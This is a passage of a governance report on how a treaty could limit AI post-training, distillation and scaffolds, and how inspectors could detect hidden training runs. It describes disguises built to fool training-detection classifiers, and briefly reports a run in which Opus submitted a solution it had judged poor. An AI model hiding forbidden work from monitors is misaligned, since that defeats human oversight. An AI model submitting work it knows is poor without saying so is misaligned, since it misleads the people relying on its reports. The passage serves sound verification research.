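DeepSeek also tried to match the distilled model without a teacher, by applying reinforcement learning to the same 32-billion-parameter base model for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled model, and scored lower on every other test in the comparison.

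The paper gives enough detail to estimate the computation roughly. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, so 10,000 steps produced about 5.1 million answers. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would take about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the formulas given earlier.

| Training | Starting score on AIME 2024 | Final score | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
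| *s1*, 1,000 examples | 26.7 | 50.0 | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| *s1*, 59,000 examples | 26.7 | 53.3 | 7 × 10^20 |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | about 27 (sibling model) | 72.6 | 4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same base | about 27 (sibling model) | 47.0 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning on a much larger base) | 15.6 | 77.9 | 1.6 × 10^22 |

The first thousand examples added far more capability per unit of computation than anything that followed. Distillation also outperformed reinforcement learning on the smaller base model, using about a third of the computation. These figures exclude the computation used to make the teacher models, and a different counting rule would change the totals.

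The last row is more relevant to whether post-training can take models beyond existing abilities, because R1-Zero had no stronger model to copy. It started from a base model that solved about one AIME problem in six and ended with a score close to o1's. The size and quality of the base model seem to have been essential. DeepSeek reports that its early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed to improve AIME scores, and that large gains came only with bigger models. Small models can still gain something, since DeepSeek later raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score to 22.3 per cent. But *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that progress beyond existing abilities may need stronger base models as well as larger reinforcement learning runs. If that is right, a ceiling on pre-training also limits what post-training can achieve.

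### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

A model may score higher after reinforcement learning because it can solve new problems, or because it more often solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Many attempts can reveal an ability that a single attempt would usually miss. If the original model matches the trained one when both get many attempts, the training has probably made existing abilities more reliable.

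*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

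Lucky guesses might explain some of the base models' successes, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that the base model might have written them itself. By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student stayed ahead of its base model in their tests however many attempts each had. Distillation had given the student abilities that its base model lacked but its teacher already had.

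*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model solved all 29 without reinforcement learning. But 23.5 per cent of its single attempts were already correct, so these problems were well within its reach and couldn't show much about whether the training adds new abilities. The paper attributes most of the improvement from short training to better formatting of answers, and finds a modest real gain in reasoning from longer training.

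### Evidence that it can

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a small artificial setting where they could check every step. They trained a model from scratch on rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". The task was to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts, such as combining the two rules above into "bae becomes a".

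Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts and none at the two hardest levels. Afterwards it could reliably solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had worked out valid shortcuts absent from its training data and reused them on new problems. The researchers found a similar result on simplifying logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary open language model.

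This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new methods, but the problems were hard mainly because of the token limit. The untrained model already had every rule it needed and might have solved more of the problems with a higher limit. Training enabled it to do in 256 tokens what would otherwise have taken more, which resembles the trade-off between training and inference in the previous section.

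Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own successful answers. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved faster at first and then stopped improving. A successful answer can contain invalid steps that didn't affect the result, and the model learned to copy them. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it discourages steps that appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones. This is a reason to doubt that repeatedly retraining a model on its best answers will keep improving it for long, at least in the method's simplest form.

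Zhai and colleagues tested agents that use tools, giving models 64 attempts at each question and up to five searches per attempt. On questions that need two dependent searches, such as finding the nationality of a particular film's director, reinforcement learning raised the number the model could solve from 77 to 81 out of 100, with five gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen 22 per cent of the time. On questions that need two independent searches, the model again gained five and lost one. The combined split of ten gains to two losses would happen by chance only about 4 per cent of the time, so the effect is probably real but small.

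The same paper found no change in mathematics and presents this as consistent with Yue and colleagues, but the training hadn't included any mathematics. As with capability tests, 64 failed attempts don't prove that a model can't solve a problem.

### Why a stronger teacher helps

The usual method of reinforcement learning for reasoning, called GRPO, explains part of the disagreement. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and the algorithm gives each attempt an "advantage":

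Advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a single success in 16 attempts has an advantage of about 3.9, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. The algorithm makes the successful answer more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail all 16 more than 98 per cent of the time.

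Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, but a little guidance from a teacher can help a model succeed where it otherwise wouldn't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used many attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, then gave the model guidance from a teacher on a few of them. Once some attempts succeeded, ordinary reinforcement learning could build on them. This method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts more consistently than reinforcement learning alone.

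*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a February 2026 survey, describes the dispute as unresolved. It suggests that the outcome depends on how well the base model can already do the task. Reinforcement learning improves reliability on tasks where the model often succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. The later experiments fit this account, but most used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the largest commercial runs may not behave the same way.

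The dispute also matters less to a treaty than it might seem. Suppose an AI research project has 50 steps and one bad step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish the project about once in 200 tries. At 99 per cent, it will finish 60 per cent of the time. Training that only made the model more reliable at each step would turn a nearly useless research assistant into a good one. A user could get the same result from repeated attempts only by checking each step, which is often impossible in research. A prohibition should therefore be based on what a model can do dependably, whether or not its base model could have done it once in a thousand attempts.

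### How large reinforcement learning runs have become

Developers publish little about how much computation fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning add. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took a fifth as much computation as pre-training its base model. If the whole of R1's training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the reinforcement learning would have taken around 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

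DeepSeek's own figures suggest that the reinforcement learning run used much less compute than Epoch AI estimated. It occupied 512 H800 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s, for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed at most 3.6 × 10^23 operations in that time. To reach Epoch AI's estimate, they would have had to work at nearly full 8-bit speed throughout, and reinforcement learning rarely uses chips that efficiently.

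Counting tokens gives an even lower estimate. The model generated about 5.3 million answers, and it uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the run would have taken 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The true average may have been higher or lower, and very long answers take more computation than the formula allows for.

| Method of estimating R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | FLOP | Against the MIRI draft's post-training cap |
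|---|---|---|
| A fifth of pre-training | 7 × 10^23 | 7 times the cap |
| Chip-hours, with the chips at half their 16-bit speed | 1.8 × 10^23 | Nearly twice the cap |
| Tokens generated and trained on | 1.6 × 10^22 | About a sixth of the cap |

The draft counts operations rather than chip-hours, so the last row is probably closest to its legal meaning. An inspector might therefore have to approve as ordinary post-training the run that took DeepSeek's base model from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME. The run would still have been difficult to hide, because at DeepSeek's efficiency 16 chips would have needed about 264 days, and a model of that size would hardly fit on them for training.

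Runs of this kind have probably grown much larger since. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated in 2025, the next tenfold increase would have taken only a few months and would put a run like R1-Zero's above the cap by even the lowest of the three estimates. The cap may therefore restrict the largest attempts to go beyond the frontier but barely affect distillation.

### What open weights change

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, others can build on the model without repeating its pre-training. The *s1* project did not have to pre-train a model. Its student model came from Alibaba and its teacher from Google, and the final training run cost about $14 at the $2 per chip-hour that *DeepSeek-R1* assumes. DeepSeek also used other companies' models as students, and it spent about 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, creating its fine-tuning data.

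A government can stop the next large pre-training run, but it can't recall models that people have already downloaded. The copies are on private computers, and most of their owners have done nothing wrong. Anyone with a copy can apply new post-training methods to it as they appear. For example, someone who downloaded DeepSeek's base model before a treaty could try a reinforcement learning method discovered years later. Reinforcement learning seems to work best on large, capable base models, so releasing one strong base model may weaken a treaty more than releasing many small finished models.

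How much further training adds to the danger depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. In early 2025 the gap in mathematical reasoning was short. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 about four months later, in January 2025. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, against the 79.2 that DeepSeek gives for o1. It was further behind on GPQA Diamond, with 71.5 against 77.3 for o1. One pair of models can't establish a general lag, and the gap can change suddenly when a company publishes a model or stops publishing them.

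Open models would probably lag closed ones by less after a treaty took effect than they did before it. Closed developers could no longer move ahead with larger training runs, while anyone with access to their models could keep distilling them into open ones. Negotiators should therefore assume that the best closed model's abilities will probably spread, unless the treaty also restricts who can use it.

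### Controlling access to the best teacher

A treaty might authorise one international project to operate a model stronger than any that outsiders may train, perhaps for medical research or safety work. That model would also be the best one to distil from. If outsiders could query it freely, they could copy some of its abilities by training on its answers, in runs too small for inspectors to notice, whatever limit the treaty set on training.

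A limit on the number of questions would help only against large-scale copying. *s1* collected answers to 59,000 questions from its teacher model and kept 1,000 of them. A busy company might ask that many questions in an ordinary week. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, at the length assumed above, come to about 7 billion tokens, a volume the project could ration more easily. The project could also require customers to identify themselves and forbid them to train on what they receive. Inspectors would then look for violations in the access logs.

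Hiding the model's reasoning would probably be more effective, because both demonstrations trained the student on full chains of reasoning and not just on answers. The project could show the reasoning to inspectors, who need it to monitor the model, and give customers only conclusions. But a teacher model can also help without revealing its reasoning, by scoring a student's attempts for reinforcement learning in subjects where no program can check the answer. DeepSeek did something like this when it used V3 to compare pairs of answers and trained a reward model on 66,000 of the resulting judgements. The curriculum experiment suggests that guidance on a few well-chosen problems may also be enough.

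It would be safest for the project to supply only finished results, such as a candidate drug or a checked proof, and not let outsiders converse with the model. That would sacrifice much of the model's usefulness and give the project's members considerable power over everyone else. As a compromise, the project could let outsiders use a weaker model whose abilities the treaty could tolerate in anyone's hands, and reserve the strongest one for approved work on its own computers. The project would also have to keep the weights from being stolen, because its own staff could otherwise become the easiest route to a copy, without any distillation.

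## Scaffolds and tools as capability growth outside training

Post-training changes a model's parameters, so a treaty can at least treat it as training. A scaffold does not change them, and writing one requires neither a large cluster nor a copy of the model. The 5- to 20-fold figure for improvements after pre-training comes from a review by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They found that most of the techniques they surveyed, including tool use, prompting and scaffolding, were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation. But they ran no experiments, and the models of 2023 were much weaker than today's. More recent tests measure scaffolds directly and show gains ranging from nothing to about 80 percentage points.

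### What each part of a scaffold does

A language model only produces text. To call a tool, it writes a request, such as a search query, in an agreed format. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, so the model can use facts that were not in its training data.

Code execution is a tool call in which the model writes a program and the scaffold runs it. The model sees the output and any error messages, and can correct the program. Code execution helps because a program applies a rule the same way every time, while a model working in text often makes mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, wrote its own tools when it played unfamiliar puzzle games in a scaffold that could run code. In a maze game with guards, it started with a navigation program, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, according to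 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Scaffolds also manage memory, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. A simple scaffold drops the oldest text when it reaches the limit, so the model loses what it learned at the start of a long job. A better one uses compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The scaffold also determines whether the model's private reasoning carries over from one step to the next. If it doesn't, the model has to work out the situation again before every action.

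Repeated attempts help if something can pick out the good ones, and a second model can do this when no program can check the work. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the 50-step project from the previous section about once in 200 tries. Suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of the wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and gives the model one more try at each step it catches. The success rate per step rises to 97.2 per cent (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9), and the model finishes the project 24 per cent of the time. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a checker often makes the same mistakes as the model it checks.

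A scaffold can also organise several agents, often copies of the same model with different instructions. One might plan, others do parts of the work, and another review the results. The memory limit applies to each agent separately, so none has to keep track of the whole job. Caparelli Piochi notes that a single task may involve hundreds of calls to the model.

### The ARC-AGI results

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. Players score higher the fewer actions they need compared with human testers. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published Astra's scores under two harnesses on the same day. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning and to compact long conversations.

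| Reasoning effort | Score in Standard harness (%) | Score in Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) | Cost in Standard harness | Cost in Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
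| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting, and on games Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens in the adapter. A limit on inference computation would not have prevented this gain.

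OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model's reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while using a sixth of the output tokens, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so it's debatable whether the adapter adds ability or the Standard harness takes some away. This makes little difference to a treaty, because either way an inspector using the Standard harness would have recorded 62.7 per cent for a model that could score nearly 100 per cent once customers changed two settings.

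Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a more elaborate scaffold for an older test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. The system makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle, using models from three companies. Eight attempts use text, ten use pictures of the grids, and eleven involve writing programs. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and choose the final guesses.

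| System | ARC-AGI-2 score (%) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9 | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2 | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement software | 54.0 | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9 | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | $2.40 |

The Gemini entry was also a scaffolded system, built by the company Poetiq, though Land describes it as a standalone model. The best baseline is GPT-5.2 at its highest setting, which made 21 of the 29 attempts and did all the judging. The scaffold added 20 points for about 20 times the cost. Extra spending alone doesn't explain the gain, since GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 and scored only 1.3 points higher.

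The judges accounted for part of the improvement. On the public puzzles, which contain 167 grids, they found seven correct answers that a majority vote would have missed, and judging made up only 13 per cent of the cost. On one puzzle, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong answer and 8 on another, but the judges included the only correct attempt among their two guesses. They still missed a correct attempt on 17 grids.

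Land, an independent researcher, built the system over several months with help from AI and published the code. A full run on the 120 public puzzles cost about $2,400.

### Where elaborate scaffolds add little

Other tests have found much smaller gains. METR (2026), a research organisation, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. It compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI optimised for their own models. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other, Triframe, has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

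METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, which is practically a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent, so Codex may have been worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. METR warns that its adaptations of Claude Code and Codex were rough, and that companies design these products for users who check on the work. In one Claude Code run, Opus followed its plan to the end, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

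These results are compatible with the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Even ReAct gives a model tools and returns the results of its actions. A scaffold probably helps a lot when it supplies something essential that was missing, such as memory, and less when it only reorganises a process that already works.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds on five models, using questions that require searching the web and reading files. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart on the harder questions, or 14 points if attempts spoiled by a software fault count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. A scaffold that combines a planner, an actor and a rater did better than ReAct, a plain loop, on the harder questions with Anthropic's models but not with Google's or OpenAI's. The comparison is imperfect because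 ReAct had a different web tool and all the models ran with reasoning turned off.

A scaffold that works on one kind of task may not help on another. Land tuned the system for ARC puzzles and offers no evidence that it would work elsewhere. The system scored 94.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 without being tuned for that test, but those puzzles are of the same kind. Seemingly sensible instructions to work through set stages or look for symmetry lowered performance on the hardest puzzles, apparently because every attempt then followed the same approach.

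Newer models can also make an old scaffold unnecessary. Land's system led the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard when ARC Prize announced its result in February 2026, but newer models soon narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, compared with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW admits that its coverage compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9 in the adapter, which made the model improvement look larger than it was.

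But newer models can benefit from scaffolds too, as Astra did. Starace predicted before the experiment that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, yet among the three Anthropic models tested, the most capable gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

### What the MIRI draft covers

The MIRI draft's training limits don't apply to scaffolds. Suppose a lawful model works for a year, keeps notes on what succeeded, and builds a library of programs like those Astra wrote for its games. It might become far more useful, but neither the notes nor the programs are parameters, so no training run has taken place.

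Article I might still apply in an extreme case. It forbids states from developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means", and Article II defines AI as a "computational system", which could include a model together with its scaffold. Using a scaffold to turn a lawful model into a superintelligence would therefore violate the agreement, but only once the superintelligence existed. The limits on training are supposed to stop developers long before that point. Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, but only those described elsewhere in the agreement, and no other article limits scaffolds.

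### Testing with the best known scaffold

If a treaty included capability tests, the technical body could keep a set of scaffolds and judge each model by its highest score with any of them. It would need several because different models do best with different ones. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Developers would also have to hand over the settings they use in their own products. Otherwise, inspectors could underestimate a model, as tests with the Standard harness underestimated Astra.

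The tests would be affordable: if each run cost $2,400, as Land's did, testing 50 models with 10 scaffolds each would cost $1.2 million. Taking the highest of a model's ten scores would slightly overestimate its ability, because some scores would be lucky, but under a ban overestimating is safer than underestimating. Caparelli Piochi also proposes that providers declare the largest inference budget they allow, and that evaluators test for dangerous abilities at that budget.

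The technical body would have to learn about a much better scaffold before it could retest models with it. A company with a valuable scaffold might prefer to keep it secret, so the treaty could offer rewards for such reports, much as software companies pay people who report security flaws. The body would also need a safety margin for scaffolds that nobody has invented yet. Because the gains vary so much, it would be better to set a separate margin for each test, based on how far existing scaffolds move the scores.

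### Limiting agents or controlling the model

Agents are hard to count, so a limit on how many run at once would be hard to enforce, even though it seems attractive if the main fear is thousands of copies of a model doing AI research together. For example, Land's system could make its 29 attempts one after another and get the same answers later, and a single agent can act as planner, worker and reviewer in turn.

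Computation per hour is easier to measure. Article VII of the MIRI draft lets the technical body limit how fast chips run in declared facilities, although Scher and colleagues intended this to help inspectors tell inference from training. Such a limit could slow a very large project, but it wouldn't affect undeclared clusters. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s running a 100-billion-parameter model could generate about 79,000 tokens a second, enough for nearly 1,600 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. At a tenth of that speed, they could still support about 160.

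Controlling the underlying model would be more effective. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for forbidden uses, restrict tools, and withdraw the model if someone discovers a dangerous scaffold. Land's system depended on three such companies, and losing access to GPT-5.2 alone would have crippled it.

Partial restrictions would do much less. In the official run, a privacy setting disabled OpenAI's tool calls, so the models couldn't test and correct their programs as they worked. But Land's own software could still run the finished programs, and the system scored only about three points lower than on the public puzzles. In the public run, 84 per cent of requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors, and the software retried them. Each company saw only the requests to its own models, so inspectors might need records from all three to recognise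 what the whole system was doing.

None of this control is possible once a developer has published a model's parameters. Caparelli Piochi accepts that developers of these models could do no more than disclose inference budgets in the documentation. The larger safety margin suggested earlier for published models would therefore have to cover years of future scaffolds.

### Banning the scaffolds themselves

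A treaty provision prohibiting the software directly would be very hard to write. A definition that covered any program that makes a model perform better would include web browsers, calculators and search engines. If the definition covered only particular structures, such as loops that call a model more than ten times, programmers could evade it by rearranging the code. Some improvements involve no new software. OpenAI tripled Sol's score by changing two settings, and Land got better results by removing instructions from the prompts. A ban on having one model check another's work would also outlaw a common way of monitoring AI systems for misuse.

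Enforcement would be no easier. The MIRI draft's research ban relies partly on few people having the necessary skills, and Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. They also cite an estimate of 47 million professional software developers worldwide, many of whom could write a loop that calls a model, saves notes and retries after errors. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent for controlling software, since the United States restricted cryptography as a military technology until 1996, but cryptography is a much narrower category than programs that call an AI model.

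Models can also write their own scaffolds. The programs Astra used in the maze game didn't exist when the game began, so no inspector could have reviewed them beforehand. A ban on publishing scaffolds would stop people from sharing useful software, but a capable model with permission to run code could still write its own.

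## What inspectors could see of each activity

A rule against fine-tuning, distillation or better scaffolds has little force if a government can break it without anyone noticing. Inspectors would have to find the places where people could do forbidden work, then determine what was happening there.

Large pre-training runs leave far more evidence than anything else a developer does. The table compares five cases. The pre-training case is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which occupied 16,384 H100s for at least 54 days, according to figures Rahman cites. The others are DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the invented small firm that fine-tuned a sanctioned model, the *s1* distillation project and Land's puzzle-solving scaffold. The power figures assume 1.1 kilowatts a chip, the peak load used for a simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). The chip costs assume $500,000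 for every 16 chips.

| Trace | Large pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Scaffold building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16,384 | 512 | 16 | 16 | None of its own |
| Duration | 54 days or more | 8 days | 16 hours | 26 minutes | Months of programming |
| Power | 18 megawatts | 0.6 megawatts | 18 kilowatts | 18 kilowatts | A desktop computer |
| Network traffic | Constant and heavy between chips | Heavy during updates, light while the model writes | Within one small cluster | Within one small cluster, plus questions to the teacher | Requests to models |
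| Cost of chips | $510 million | $16 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | None |
| Staff | Large team, builders and suppliers | Specialist team | A few people | A few people | One person |
| Most useful log | The data centre's job records | Job records and changes to the model | Rental or job records | The teacher's records of 59,000 questions | The model owner's records of requests |

The distillation run used about a thousandth as many chips as Meta did and finished in under an hour. A developer who rents chips leaves no purchase to trace, but the cloud company has a record of the customer and the hours rented.

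### Finding the chips

The MIRI draft gives each government 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it to a declared site. Governments would then keep a register of serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Scher and colleagues expect large data centres to be easy to find, because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. For smaller ones, they rely on each country's own authorities, whom foreign inspectors could accompany.

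Power demand shows why size matters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) equates 100 megawatts with the demand of about 80,000 households. The last column of the table below uses the speed assumed earlier for 16 H100s.

| Chips at one site | Power | Households with the same demand | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110 megawatts | 88,000 | 3 hours |
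| 10,000 | 11 megawatts | 8,800 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.1 megawatts | 880 | 12 days |
| 100 | 110 kilowatts | 88 | 4 months |
| 16 | 18 kilowatts | 14 | 2 years |

A site that uses as much electricity as a city needs its own grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. A site with 1,000 chips uses no more electricity than many factories, and one with 100 chips uses about as much as a block of flats. A 1,000-chip site could still reach the Strict Threshold in 12 days, so inspectors would need more than electricity records to find sites of that size.

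Inspectors would probably start with sales records. Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make chips. Smuggled chips may have no formal records, and a government that expected a ban might stockpile chips before it began. The danger depends on how many chips inspectors miss, so finding a large share isn't enough. If a country had a million chips and inspectors located 99 per cent of them, the missing 10,000 could reach the Strict Threshold in little more than a day.

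### How training differs from inference

At a known site, inspectors still need to check that the chips only run models. Training differs physically from inference in ways they can measure. The backward pass makes training take about three times as much computation per token as inference, and most of that difference becomes extra electricity use. At the end of each training step, a program called the optimiser updates the parameters. This mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging corrections, often about once a second, so the whole building's power demand rises and falls.

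*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether the readings chips already report about themselves are enough to detect training. The researchers recorded nine readings a second from NVIDIA chips, including power, temperature, memory use and data transfer. None of these reveals a customer's code, data or model. The dataset covers 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop card to the B200: 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers tried to disguise 421 of the training runs.

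They used the recordings to build a classifier, a program that labels each stretch of activity as training or not. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time. For each kind of chip, a version built without data from that kind was right at least 99 per cent of the time, so inspectors might not need a new classifier for every product.

The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and rebuilding the classifier to catch them. To imitate a disguise that inspectors hadn't foreseen, they rebuilt the classifier without one family of disguises at a time, then tested it on that family. Average accuracy was 92.2 per cent. The worst results, between 43 and 87 per cent, came from disguises designed by someone who had studied how an earlier version of the classifier worked. The classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguises spread over several chips.

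These are good results, but they don't transfer directly to a treaty. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of non-training activity as training. At a site with 10,000 chips that only ran models, it would wrongly flag about 300 of them at any moment. Inspectors could require stronger evidence before each alarm, but they would then miss more training. The largest machines in the study had eight chips, so the results don't show how well the method works on thousands.

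The more serious limitation is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the chip protects its readings from tampering, signs them before sending them, and proves that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. A cloud company checking on its customers has most of this already. But a treaty's inspectors would often be checking on a government that owned the data centre and could send them false readings.

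### Measuring from outside the chip

Inspectors could bring their own sensors. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and sampled the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models that they had not used to build it.

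They also tried four disguises, all of which slowed training, by 28 to 69 per cent. A classifier built to resist disguises in general detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth was a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters, so each update is short and leaves a fainter trace. The classifier detected it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, but adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

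Both studies taught a program to recognize training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded a particular chip's current during permitted work and then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different, so inspectors don't have to guess what disguises an operator might use. The method found all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

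One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if that rate were typical, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could cope by looking for many alarms at once, because a hidden run on 1,000 chips should trigger alarms on all of them together, while chance errors would be scattered across the site.

Kimpson's method also depends on the original recordings. If inspectors forget to record some kind of permitted work, they will usually find out from constant false alarms. But if the operator contaminates the recordings with training, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can run some known training to check that the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found that this test does not expose every kind of contamination. The experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters.

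Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive and intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked instead for the regular pattern that training produces in a whole building's power supply, using only two meter readings a second. In five-minute samples, they detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of samples from sites running models. The best disguise they tried hid training in 73 per cent of samples, but after a full day they still detected 87 per cent of the disguised runs. That disguise also nearly doubled the computation needed to train a small model to the same standard.

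The power data came from a simulation, because companies keep real measurements secret. A site that runs large batches of tests on a finished model may also use power in a regular rhythm, so that rhythm doesn't prove training.

A building's meter also detects pre-training much better than post-training. In the simulation, small training and fine-tuning runs made up a tenth of the workload even at sites counted as innocent, and the researchers looked only for one dominant run. A tenth of a 10,000-chip site is 1,000 chips, which could reach the MIRI draft's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP in about 28 hours.

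### Network traffic and repeated jobs

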